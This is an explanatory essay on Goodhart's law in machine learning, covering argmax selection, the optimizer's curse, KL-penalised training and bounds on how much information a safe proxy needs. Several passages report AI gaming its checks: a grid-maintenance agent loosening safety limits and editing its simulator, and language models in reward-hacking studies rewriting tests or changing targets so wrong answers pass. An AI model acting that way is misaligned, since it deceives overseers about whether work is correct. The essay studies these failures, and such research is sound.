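# Goodhart's law when a proxy is maximized outright and when optimization is kept near its starting point

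## Why does choosing the highest-scoring option from a large space go wrong?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about British monetary policy in 1975. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit its later wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern. In machine learning, the measure is a proxy reward U, the score that training or search tries to increase. It stands in for the true reward V, the value the designers wanted. For chatbots, U usually comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they will prefer.

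The most worrying form of the law concerns argmax selection, which means taking the option with the highest proxy score, U, out of every option available. Designers compare U with what they want, V, on ordinary options that weren't selected for high scores, and find that the two agree. But the full space of options (every possible essay, program or plan) is vastly larger than that sample, and the argument assumes that it contains some options with very high U and very low V. It also assumes that the search is strong enough to find them and that nobody corrects the proxy when the first odd winners appear. If all of this holds, the winner is bad, however well U and V agreed on the sample.

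A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a 2023 post by Thomas and Kwa, gives an example of this problem. Smiles on human-looking faces are a decent sign of happy people in any world like the present one, but they stop being a sign of that in a world where smiling dummies far outnumber people.

Choosing the highest-scoring option goes wrong only if a bad option outscores every good one, which is a stronger condition than some bad options scoring well. This is easy to believe in a space of billions of loosely constrained possibilities, because a high score can come from real quality or from an error in the proxy, and there are usually more ways to get the error. Whether it happens still depends on the particular proxy and space, and in principle the claim could be shown to be false for them.

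In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) apply the argument to general-purpose AI. They consider the candidate models that score highest on the proxy U, and ask what happens to the true goal V as that group shrinks towards nothing. Their answer, which draws on Majka and El-Mhamdi and on El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), depends on whether V or the gap between U and V takes extreme values more often. If V does, increasing U continues to raise V. If the gap does, the correlation between U and V among the top scorers falls to zero or turns negative, and once it is negative, further optimization lowers V.

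Nobody can write V down, so nobody can measure how the gap behaves at its extremes. Maier and colleagues conclude that the breaking point can't be located in advance, which is hard to dispute. Their claim that the harmful regime is a plausible default has weaker support. Not knowing a distribution is no evidence that it is the harmful kind, and they concede that the theorems cover specific families of distributions. The main support for the claim is their remark that the gap can grow along any of the many dimensions a proxy leaves unconstrained, which restates the claim about the large space.

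### When the top scorer is still the best bet

This kind of failure is called extremal Goodhart. It happens because options with extreme scores differ in kind from those on which the proxy worked. People often confuse it with regressional Goodhart, a much milder effect in which the chosen option falls short of its score because selecting on a noisy score also selects for the noise.

Suppose the proxy U is the true value V plus independent noise, where V and the noise are both normal with mean zero and equal variance. An option with a high U then probably has both a high V and some luck, and the best guess for V is half of U. That guess is 4 for an option that scores 8, and 3 for one that scores 6. The option that scores 8 is therefore the better choice, even though its V is probably lower than its score.

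Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even when every estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest favours estimates that err upward. If three alternatives are all truly worth zero and their estimates have independent standard normal errors, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85.

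The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* that paper, fixed a simulation error that had understated the disappointment. The corrected figure is 0.54 when neighbouring true values are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. The top estimate belongs to the truly best alternative 73% of the time with a gap of 1 and 98% with a gap of 3, against 33% with no gap. Their remedy is a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate back towards what seemed plausible beforehand. When every estimate is equally noisy and starts from the same prior expectation, this changes the forecast but not the ranking.

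Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the Goodhart effects, since any inexact metric produces it. A LessWrong post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that it hardly counts as a Goodhart effect, because the measure was imperfect before anyone optimized it and is no worse at the upper end, so its relationship to the goal hasn't collapsed. That seems right for the argument about AI, since a shortfall of this kind is a reason to discount a score but not to stop seeking high ones.

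Thomas and Kwa keep the assumption that the noise is independent of V but let the noise have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the noise has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the very highest scores come almost entirely from noise, and the expected V of those options falls back to that of a random option. If the noise has a tail lighter than exponential, expected V keeps rising without limit as the score rises. But this can fail when the noise depends on V. In a counterexample they discuss, the noise is light-tailed and unbiased but appears only when V is middling. Expected V then stops growing, because an extremely high score is more likely to come from a middling option with lucky noise than from an excellent option with none.

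If the noise is independent of V, however, the worst outcome is that optimization doesn't improve V at all. Another commenter objected that "catastrophic" is a strange word for ending up where one started. Thomas and Kwa replied that they had the machine-learning term "catastrophic forgetting" in mind, and that anything worse would require some dependence between the error and V. They also said they thought extremal Goodhart was the more important problem, though not the one they had modelled.

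### How the relation breaks at the extreme

Manheim and Garrabrant split extremal Goodhart into two cases. In one, which they call model insufficiency, a single relationship between proxy and goal holds everywhere, but the proxy is a simplified version of it that fits only the region the data came from. Their example is a low-degree polynomial fit, which omits higher-order terms because they are tiny in the observed range. Selection then moves outside that range, to where those terms matter.

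An invented example shows how abrupt this can be. Suppose an option has one feature, s, and its true reward is V = s − s³/300. Among ordinary options, s stays below 3 and the cubic term subtracts at most 0.09, so the proxy U = s nearly equals V. As s increases further, U keeps rising, but V peaks at about 6.7 when s = 10, returns to zero near s = 17, and falls to −60 at s = 30.

Their other case is a change in regime, where the relationship differs from one region to another. Wind speed and height follow one pattern below the atmospheric boundary layer and a different one above it. An instrument can also cause the change. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so a given reading near the top of the scale goes with more damage than the same formula predicts. With model insufficiency, someone trying to fix the proxy could in principle find the missing term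 by measuring more carefully in the ordinary region, but after a change in regime, even a perfect fit to that region would be wrong outside it.

An example from Garrabrant shows how a hard limit on what is possible can produce the turn. Suppose U and V each follow a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.8, and no option exists outside a circle of radius 5 around the origin (both numbers are arbitrary). The circle excludes only about one draw in 5,000, so a designer who checked a few hundred options would find a strong correlation and no sign of a boundary.

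Without the circle, expected V is 0.8U for every U. The line V = 0.8U meets the circle at U = 5/√1.64, or about 3.9, where V is about 3.1. Past that point, V can be at most √(25 − U²), which falls to zero at U = 5. Average V starts to fall slightly earlier, near U = 3.7, because the circle already excludes some of the options with the highest V.

Best-of-n sampling gives a convenient scale for how hard one has to search to reach a given level of U. It draws n outputs from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest U. A policy gives each possible output a probability, and the starting policy is the model before any optimization against the proxy. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in units called nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Between the best-of-n distribution and the starting policy, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. For several levels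 of U, the table gives the average V of options at that level and the number of draws needed for an average of one to score above it.

| U | Average V at that U | Draws (n) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 44 | 2.8 |
| 3.0 | 2.4 | 800 | 5.7 |
| 3.7 | 2.7 | 19,000 | 8.9 |
| 3.9 | 2.6 | 80,000 | 10 |
| 4.5 | 2.0 | 130 million | 18 |
| 4.9 | 0.9 | 45 trillion | 30 |

Someone who keeps the best of a thousand draws does well and could not guess that the curve bends. Reaching the bend takes tens of thousands of draws, and losing most of the gain takes tens of trillions. Argmax selection over the whole disc goes straight to U = 5, V = 0. Whether optimizing the proxy works in this example therefore depends almost entirely on how strongly one optimizes. The counts depend on the normal curve's thin tails and on the radius, so they can't be assumed to hold for a real reward model.

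The unlimited search ends at V = 0, the value of an average draw, so it loses its earlier gains but does no further harm. This fairly mild result depends on the circle, where the point of highest U happens to have average V. With a lopsided boundary, that point could have a much lower V.

### Why the loss can go below the starting point

Competition for resources is one reason to expect a lopsided boundary. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people care about and a robot whose proxy includes only some of them. People always prefer more of each attribute, but increasing any attribute always uses some of a shared pool of resources. The paper's first theorem shows that if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot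 could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Four attributes matter equally: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. V is their sum, and the budget requires that their squares add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is the hardest. The designers in the example include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, U. If, for instance, revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, the whole budget is used and V is 16. As the system shifts resources towards the attributes in the proxy, V rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls. If no attribute can go below zero, revenue and engagement quality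 end at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. V is then 14.1, lower than at the start, even though U has risen throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

Their second theorem is about how far V can fall. Suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can sink low enough. Then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually takes V below any given level. They also prove the converse, that the guarantee fails without the first condition.

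One commenter under Thomas and Kwa's post found the result unsurprising and perhaps misleading, because the budget assumption rules out improving one attribute without worsening another. The objection has some force, since a new medicine can both work better and cost less to make. If many such improvements are available, optimizing an incomplete proxy could work well for a long time. But once they run out, further gains in one attribute require losses in another, and a strong optimizer reaches that stage sooner than a weak one.

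The robot in this model starts from a given state and improves it in small steps, rather than jumping to the best-scoring state, and V rises at first. The harm comes later, because the robot keeps optimizing the same proxy indefinitely. For AI training, this means that starting somewhere good and moving gradually does not by itself defeat the extremal argument, though stopping, or changing the proxy in time, would. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot holds the omitted attributes constant, gains in a suitably chosen U are gains in V. They also show that a designer can get steady improvement by repeatedly updating the proxy to cover whatever people currently care about most, provided the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly compared with how often the designer steps in.

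### How much a safe proxy would have to contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the strongest formal version of the argument. It states, in bits, how much information about V a proxy must contain before it is safe to maximize.

Their model has outcomes, which are whole histories of what happens, and policies, which are possible ways for an agent to act. The environment determines how likely each policy is to produce each outcome. True reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about, which is what "consequentialist" means in the title. The designer specifies a proxy reward, U, once. The agent learns everything about its environment and then carries out the policy with the highest expected U.

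The authors call a result catastrophic if it falls below some threshold between two reference values, contemporary value and primordial value. Contemporary value is the best expected V from a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, useless and harmless. Primordial value is the best expected V when a fully informed agent maximizes a reward function unrelated to the designer's wishes. If the same robot had superhuman intelligence and maximized an arbitrary function of its camera images, it would rearrange the world to produce the images that score highest. The authors assume that primordial value is far lower than contemporary value.

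This changes what "no better than random" means. In the circle example, a random option was an ordinary one. Here, random actions are still ordinary, but an agent that competently pursues a random goal is disastrous. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and the number of simulation tests passed. Most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits and edits the simulator to keep passing the tests. An agent acting at random would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

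Their Theorem 1 says that if the agent's performance reaches the threshold T, and certain conditions hold, then

I(V; U) ≥ (1/p) × D(T ‖ q).

The left side is the mutual information between true and proxy reward, which is the number of bits the proxy carries about V. A fixed-length message shorter than this could not have conveyed the proxy to the agent. On the right, D(T ‖ q) is the KL divergence, this time in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that lands heads with probability q, where q is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The quantity p is the upper limit, across all outcomes, of the probability that a capable agent aiming for an outcome would get it, averaged over the possible environments. The bound grows when arbitrary goals turn out badly, which makes q small, and when no particular outcome is reliably available, which makes p small.

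A special case in the paper shows where the product comes from. Each outcome is independently safe or unsafe, with V equal to 1 or 0, and safe ones are rare. Each is also attainable with probability p, independently of whether it is safe. Policies are safe more often than outcomes are, so blind action goes fairly well, while maximizing an arbitrary reward leads to an attainable outcome that is probably unsafe. Suppose all the outcomes are divided at random into 1/p piles, and one pile, also chosen at random, is attainable. The designer has to fix U before learning which pile it is. The agent will take the top-scoring outcome in the attainable pile, so U needs a good chance of having a safe outcome at the top of every pile. This takes about D bits for each pile, and because the piles are independent, the total is about D/p bits.

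Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, nine policies in ten are safe, and we require safety half the time. In this special case, q is the share of safe outcomes, and D is about 4 bits. If one outcome in a million is attainable, the proxy must carry about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. If one in a billion is attainable, it must carry about half a gigabyte. These are lower bounds, and a proxy that met them could still be unsafe, but these sizes are achievable.

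Marklund and colleagues use a different estimate to argue that a safe proxy requires a prohibitive amount of information. They say that one outcome for a coding agent is a full record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and that a safe proxy would need millions or billions of such outcomes as a contingency plan. But by their own account, the D factor reflects the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are. It reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are as rare as one in two to the power of several trillion. That could well be true among all possible strings of log data, since nearly all of them are gibberish, but it is far less obvious among outcomes that somebody could actually bring about. The theorem holds either way, but whether the amount of information is "astronomical" depends on two quantities that nobody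 has measured.

Two of the conditions are that V is independent of what is attainable and, as part of the basic set-up, that the proxy contains nothing about the environment beyond what V itself reveals. Real preferences and feedback violate both. People formed their preferences in this world, and the present state of affairs is both attainable and, for most purposes, tolerable. When people compare a model's answers, they are judging things the model really produces. In the example of the piles, this is like a designer who has some information about which pile is attainable before writing U. If the designer knew exactly which one was, the number of bits needed would drop from 4 million to 4. Actual designers are somewhere in between, and a system much more capable than its predecessors may make piles attainable that nobody has looked at. The paper suggests a similar remedy, which is to keep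 updating the proxy as the agent acts and so give up the premise that it stays fixed.

Theorem 1 also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about another that differs from it by a comma. This assumption leaves out generalization, which is the reason for training a reward model instead of keeping a list of ratings. The authors name this as a limitation.

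Their Theorem 2 is a partial answer. In it, outcomes fall into known groups, with the same true reward throughout each group and independent rewards between groups, so one judgment covers a whole group. The same bound holds, except that p is now the chance of landing anywhere in a group. Landing somewhere in a large group is easier than hitting one exact outcome, so the requirement can shrink a great deal. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement doesn't shrink in the coding example. They assume that the environment has no randomness and that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, so p is the same for a group as for a single outcome.

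That assumption removes most of the help generalization could give. In almost any environment, some history is attainable in which the grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt, though which one depends on weather, demand and many other details. For the group of all such histories, p is therefore close to 1, and the bound falls to the few bits of the D factor. The authors call their version of generalization extreme and leave a fuller treatment to later work. Theorem 2 establishes that reward models help to the extent that they generalize over groups broad enough to be reachable in most circumstances. It takes the groups as known, so it leaves open the extremal question of whether reward models generalize correctly over groups that include options unlike anything in their training data.

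Finally, the agent has complete knowledge of its environment and selects, from all possible policies, one that exactly maximizes expected U. The result depends on this competence, since a companion theorem shows that some proxies do improve on blind action if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to blind action. The authors acknowledge that present systems differ from this agent, because developers often train them by reinforcement learning, stop training early and then deploy them with frozen parameters. The authors write that such a system is not explicitly optimizing a consequentialist objective once deployed, though it might behave as if it were, and they leave open the question of when it is safe.

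## Is gradient training a choice among many options or a series of small steps?

The extremal argument assumes argmax selection over every available option, but nobody trains a neural network that way. A network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training software calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the score. It then adjusts all the weights a little to improve the score and repeats the calculation from the new position. This procedure is called gradient descent, or gradient ascent when a higher score is better. A training run evaluates only the series of slightly different networks produced by these steps, not every possible network.

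In *Selection vs Control* (2019), alignment researcher Abram Demski distinguishes selection from control. Selection generates candidates, gets feedback on each one and outputs the best. It can try any candidate at any time, trying one doesn't affect how good the others are, and only the final output counts. Control steers a single course. A heat-seeking missile, for example, gets one flight, and every turn changes which positions it can still reach.

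Demski classifies ordinary network training as selection, because it doesn't matter if early versions of the network are useless. Although local search considers only small changes to the current candidate, he treats this as a small controller inside the search that determines what to try next, while every other option stays available.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. To train a language model against a reward, developers typically have it write several answers to a prompt, score them, and adjust the weights to make the higher-scoring answers more probable. Each step selects among a handful of candidates. But the adjusted model writes the next batch, so earlier steps affect which candidates appear later, which Demski lists as a mark of control. He ends his post still somewhat confused about where the line between selection and control falls. For Goodhart's law, the set of candidates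 that ever receive a score matters most.

### Counting optimization in bits

Selection has a natural unit, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all possible outcomes by preference and count those at least as good as the one achieved. Then

bits = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good).

An outcome in the top millionth of the space counts as about 20 bits of optimization. The best of N random draws typically lands in about the top 1/N, so keeping the best of 2ⁿ draws gives roughly n bits. People began to treat "n bits of optimization" and "the best of 2ⁿ random draws" as interchangeable, and they now usually picture optimization in general as random draws.

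However, the number of bits measures how rare a result is, not how it was reached. One commenter compared two landscapes of the same size, one with a single hill and one with many. Reaching the highest point is equally improbable in both, but climbing the single hill is much easier. Yudkowsky replied that this difference concerns effort, which his measure does not include.

For neural networks, the gap between the bits and the effort is very large. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) studies a small language model with 31 million weights. It estimates the chance of drawing random weights that behave almost exactly like the trained ones at about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about 1.2 billion bits. Yudkowsky's measure would give fewer bits because it also counts networks that behave differently but perform at least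 as well. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) uses something closer to his measure, the chance that random weights fit every training example. The expected number of draws needed to find such weights is one divided by that chance.

In the circle example, about 45 bits of selection were enough to lose most of the gain in V. A billion bits of training need not cause such a loss, because those bits separate a network that has learned to predict text from one with random weights, and training against a reward model starts only after that. Even KL divergence measured from the point where reward-model training starts is a poor way to compare different training methods.

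### Garrabrant's question

Garrabrant, who used the picture of random draws himself, questioned it in a 2019 post, *How does Gradient Descent Interact with Goodhart?* His example was an AI system that designs rockets. In one procedure, the system optimizes for written specifications, and people look through its designs until they find one they approve of. In the other, it also optimizes for the approval predicted by an accurate model of a human. The second worried him more. He suspected that human approval is a good guide when people sample plans, even many of them, but a bad one when local search has optimized the plans to win approval.

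He proposed a test using a true function V and a proxy U. One would draw some points at random, draw others and move them several gradient steps up U, then compare V only among points with the same U. Otherwise, gradient ascent might look worse simply because it had reached higher values of U.

Peter Schmidt-Nielsen and a colleague ran a version of this test and posted the results as an answer. Their V was a small neural network, and U was another network of the same shape trained to copy V from 50 sampled points. They drew a million random points and applied 50 gradient steps on U to each. At equal U, the optimized points had consistently lower V than the random ones, as Garrabrant had feared. But when they trained U to match the slopes of V instead of its values, the optimized points had higher V than the random ones.

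John Maxwell's answer helps to explain the reversal. If U = V + W, where W is the error, the slope of U is the slope of V plus the slope of W, and gradient ascent mostly follows the steeper of the two. A proxy with accurate values can therefore have slopes that are useless for gradient ascent. Suppose V = x and U = x + 0.01 sin(1000x). The error never exceeds 0.01, so ranking widely spread random points by U puts them in nearly the right order. But the slope of the error swings between −10 and 10, while the slope of V is 1. Gradient ascent in small steps stops at the nearest local maximum of U, having moved x by less than 0.007.

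As in the earlier case of independent noise, Maxwell still expected the points that score highest on the proxy to be good if the error was about equally large everywhere. He doubted that machine learning meets this condition, because a model's errors are probably larger on inputs unlike its training data, which is the problem of extremal Goodhart again.

Another answer was that local search could be the safer method. Local search is like water flowing downhill across the United States, which is far more likely to reach the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, although Death Valley is lower, because much more land drains into the Mississippi. Working rockets are probably surrounded by almost-working rockets that lead towards them. A design that wins approval by spelling out a message to the experimenter would be more isolated, so local search would be less likely to reach it. This is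 plausible for rockets, but it is a guess about the search landscape. A commenter pointed out that either method can do worse on a suitably constructed problem.

David Manheim, who wrote the classification of Goodhart effects with Garrabrant, replied in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* (2019). He places gradient descent between selection and control, but nearer to selection in almost all uses, because people usually keep only the point where it ends up. He argues that the number of points visited is a bad measure of danger, since a long search may only mean that the problem is hard or the method inefficient. He suggests looking instead for a proxy value that is extreme compared with most of the space, especially on a tall, narrow peak, and for extreme input values. For example, a designer who keeps removing weight from a rocket to save money may create a structural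 weakness that no test covered.

A commenter asked how this fits with early stopping, which ends training before the score reaches its maximum. The two are compatible if a longer run usually moves the weights further from their starting point. A million random draws near the starting point and a million gradient steps in one direction are equally long searches, but only the gradient steps are likely to end somewhere extreme.

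### Training on what the model already does

The case for thinking that small steps protect against bad optima is strongest in reinforcement learning, where a model learns only from what it tries. Take the simplest policy, with one adjustable number for each possible answer y. The average gradient for that number is

π(y) × (U(y) − Ū),

where π(y) is the answer's current probability and Ū is the policy's current average reward. An answer with a spectacular score and a negligible probability gets a negligible push, whereas argmax selection would take it at once. Suppose a run samples ten million answers. An exploit with a probability of one in a million will turn up about ten times. One with a probability of one in a billion has about a 1% chance of turning up at all, and if it doesn't, its score makes no difference.

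The argument also covers what a model learns from the rewards it does get. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens whatever computations led it to the bin. Pressing the button itself might earn far more reward, but a robot that never presses it gets no update towards doing so. The fact that training favours high reward therefore doesn't show that the trained robot will pursue reward, because it favours filling bins just as strongly. Evolution favoured reproductive success, and it produced people who mostly want other things. On this view, the record of what a system did and was rewarded for predicts its behaviour better than a list of the highest-scoring policies. (A system that plans ahead might reach behaviour it has never tried.)

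This is a good reason not to assume that training will produce the highest-scoring behaviour, but a weaker reason to expect safety. Gradient training creates abilities that weren't there before, since it turns random weights into image classifiers. Those classifiers were given the right answers and didn't have to find them by trial and error, but reinforcement learning can build up new behaviour too. Real networks use the same weights for many answers, so rewarding a mild exploit can make a more extreme one more likely before the model has ever tried it. A behaviour whose probability grows by 1% per step goes from one in a million to commonplace in about 1,400 steps. Language models have also been trained on a lot of text about cheating before reinforcement learning begins, so their initial probability of cheating may not be negligible.

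In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment that tests how much the starting point matters. A model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It returns two program files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks the solution. The model can pass the test by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test. The proxy reward is for passing the test, and the true reward is for correct arithmetic on the original puzzle.

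They first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone. Although the exploit was available to all of them, six never learned to cheat and improved at the arithmetic instead, as the argument from small steps predicts. The experimenters then tried the resistant models again, but before reinforcement learning they trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Fewer than 200 of these solutions (about 1.2%) cheated. The models still hardly ever cheated when reinforcement learning began, but several picked up the exploit within 100 steps, and two reached peak rates of 80–90%. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, never picked it up.

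How each model cheated also depended on its history. One model that had found an exploit during reinforcement learning changed the target to a number it could reach. One that had imitated o4-mini overrode the test, as o4-mini had done. This result supports the claim that training amplifies what a model already does. But it is poor evidence for safety, because a developer who measured these models just before reinforcement learning would have seen a cheating rate near zero both in those that went on to cheat and in those that didn't.

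Other experiments confirm that models can find exploits through exploration alone. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that began rewriting tests during reinforcement learning without being prompted to. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model discovered how to define its own test that it would pass, and went on to do this with a wrong solution in 49.8% of its responses. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model suppressed the cheating, but mainly by preventing useful change as well, so accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's.

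Small steps can also keep a model from reaching good behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted simple grid environments for testing AI safety so that language models could act in them. The models were competent enough to find a locally rewarding strategy early, and settled into it before discovering the safe one. Further reinforcement learning didn't correct this.

### Adversarial examples

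Even a search that stays very close to its starting point can go badly wrong. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, using the gradient, to make a classifier misjudge it. A photograph of a panda altered this way can look unchanged to a person while the classifier confidently labels it a gibbon. Garrabrant mentioned such examples as a reason he worried about local search.

A simplified classifier shows where the effect comes from. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of the numbers that make up an image, with weights of equal size m, some positive and some negative. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each number moves up or down at random by a tiny amount ε, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by about 388εm (388 is the square root of 150,528). If each number instead moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the effects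 add up to 150,528εm, about 388 times as much, though the altered image is just as close to the original. It would take roughly 2 to the power of 1,100 random attempts to get even a tenth of this larger change.

Real classifiers are more complicated, but over short distances many of them behave enough like this for the attack to work. One of Manheim's warning signs would not appear, because every pixel keeps an ordinary value. His other sign, an extreme proxy value, might appear if the attack produced unusually high confidence. So staying near the starting point protects V only if the proxy has no large errors nearby, or if the search can't find them.

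### Tuning weights instead of one input

Training a language model differs from this attack in ways that make such errors harder to find. Someone building an adversarial example adjusts one input, using the slope of the classifier's score with respect to that input. Standard reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of the model that writes the answers, using only the scores of answers the model wrote. It also raises the average score over many answers, which smooths out narrow errors in the proxy.

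Smoothing works well on the rippled proxy from earlier, U = x + 0.01 sin(1000x). Suppose a policy draws x from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, and training moves the centre of the distribution to raise average U. The draws spread across many ripples, which cancel almost perfectly, so the slope of the average is almost exactly 1, the same as the slope of V, and gradient ascent raises V. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.001, the ripples can add or subtract up to about 6 from the slope, and training gets stuck again. Reinforcement learning often concentrates a policy on fewer kinds of answer, so this smoothing can weaken during a run.

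There is some direct evidence that gradient training can do better on the true goal than random choice at the same proxy score. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared gradient training with random choice among all the networks that fit the training examples perfectly. This is in effect Garrabrant's test, with accuracy on the training examples as U and accuracy on new examples as V. For one network trained on 30 handwritten digits, gradient training got 58.7% of new digits right, against 28.5% for random choice. With 600 training digits, the figures were 88.5% and 75.0%. Gradient training did better in every case they tried, though its lead generally shrank as the training data grew.

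The networks were small, with weights restricted to two values, and theory gives no single answer for other networks. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that random choice gets worse as networks become wider but better as they become deeper. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) found close agreement between the functions gradient training reaches and those random sampling favours. These results count against the idea that gradient search is inherently worse than random search at the same score, but they do not test extremal Goodhart, because the new examples resembled the training examples.

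Averaging over many prompts helps in a similar way. Suppose the gradient from each prompt has a part of length 1 that improves quality on every prompt, and an error of length 10 that points in an unrelated direction each time. The error dominates on a single prompt, but averaging over 10,000 prompts shrinks it by a factor of 100, to length 0.1, while the useful part keeps its length of 1. A large network can still partly fit these errors by learning different tricks for different prompts, particularly if training returns to the same prompts many times. Averaging also doesn't reduce errors that all the prompts share. If a reward model slightly overrates long answers, the gradient from every prompt pushes the weights towards length, and that push is as strong averaged over 10,000 prompts as it is on one.

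## What does staying close to the starting policy guarantee?

Developers who train a language model against a reward model often limit how far the model may move from where it began. The common method is a KL penalty. Training then tries to increase

average U under π − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting policy, and τ is the price of each nat of KL divergence. The divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new policy's outputs y. In other words, it averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become.

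### The best policy under a KL penalty

The policy that maximizes this quantity is the starting policy with each output's probability multiplied by exp(U/τ):

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(U(y)/τ) / Z.

Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(U(y)/τ) over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that no other policy does better, solve the formula for the reward, which gives U(y) = τ ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + τ ln Z. Put this into the objective, and the terms in π₀ cancel, leaving

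τ ln Z − τ × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every π. The second is never positive and equals zero only when π = π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory, so an output can be a long series of actions as well as a single answer.

When one output scores τ more than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7. An output with a starting probability of one in a million must therefore score about 13.8τ more than the others to become as likely as all of them together.

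An invented example shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose the starting policy gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, with U = V = 1, and a good answer 10% of the time, with U = V = 2. One time in a million it produces an exploit with U = 10 and V = −100. The table gives the best policy for three values of τ.

| τ | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average V | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
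| Starting policy | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% | 1.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 0.008% | 1.15 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 76.3% | 23.0% | 0.7% | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 1.1% | 97.6% | −97.5 | 13.4 |

Halving τ from 1 to 0.5 increases the distance from the starting policy about a hundredfold. A KL penalty discourages distance without capping it, and a large enough reward outweighs the penalty for any finite distance. At τ = 1, average V is already below its starting value, although the policy has moved only 0.13 nats and exploits the proxy in fewer than one answer in a hundred.

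As τ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring output that the starting policy could produce. Language models normally give every possible string of text some probability, so this limit is argmax selection over all strings. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this "distribution collapse". They point out that it would be undesirable even with a perfect reward, because the model would produce only one text. A very large τ leaves the model almost unchanged.

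### The penalty as a Bayesian update

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior, exp(U/τ) as the strength of the evidence, and π* as the posterior. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward that equals the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With τ = 1, the best policy is the starting model's own distribution of texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive. If one text has a 90% chance of being inoffensive and another has a 10% chance, the ratio of the first text's probability to the second's becomes nine times what it was under the starting model.

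With τ = 0.5, that factor is 81, the same as two independent observations of equal strength would give. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also interprets the coefficient this way, with a strong penalty corresponding to a modest update and a very weak one to treating the observation as nearly certain.

Korbak and colleagues argue that this reading explains why models trained with the penalty stay fluent and varied, since the target is an updated version of the original distribution. On this reading, training can fail because the target distribution is wrong or because the model doesn't get close to it. The trained model may lack some properties of π*, because the network may be unable to represent π* exactly and developers may stop the run early.

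However, the Bayesian reading gives no reason to trust the evidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that reward models are proxies with exploitable errors. In the example above, at τ = 0.5, the exploit's mistaken score counts as evidence of about 66 million to one in its favour over an ordinary answer, so applying Bayes' rule correctly gives a terrible result.

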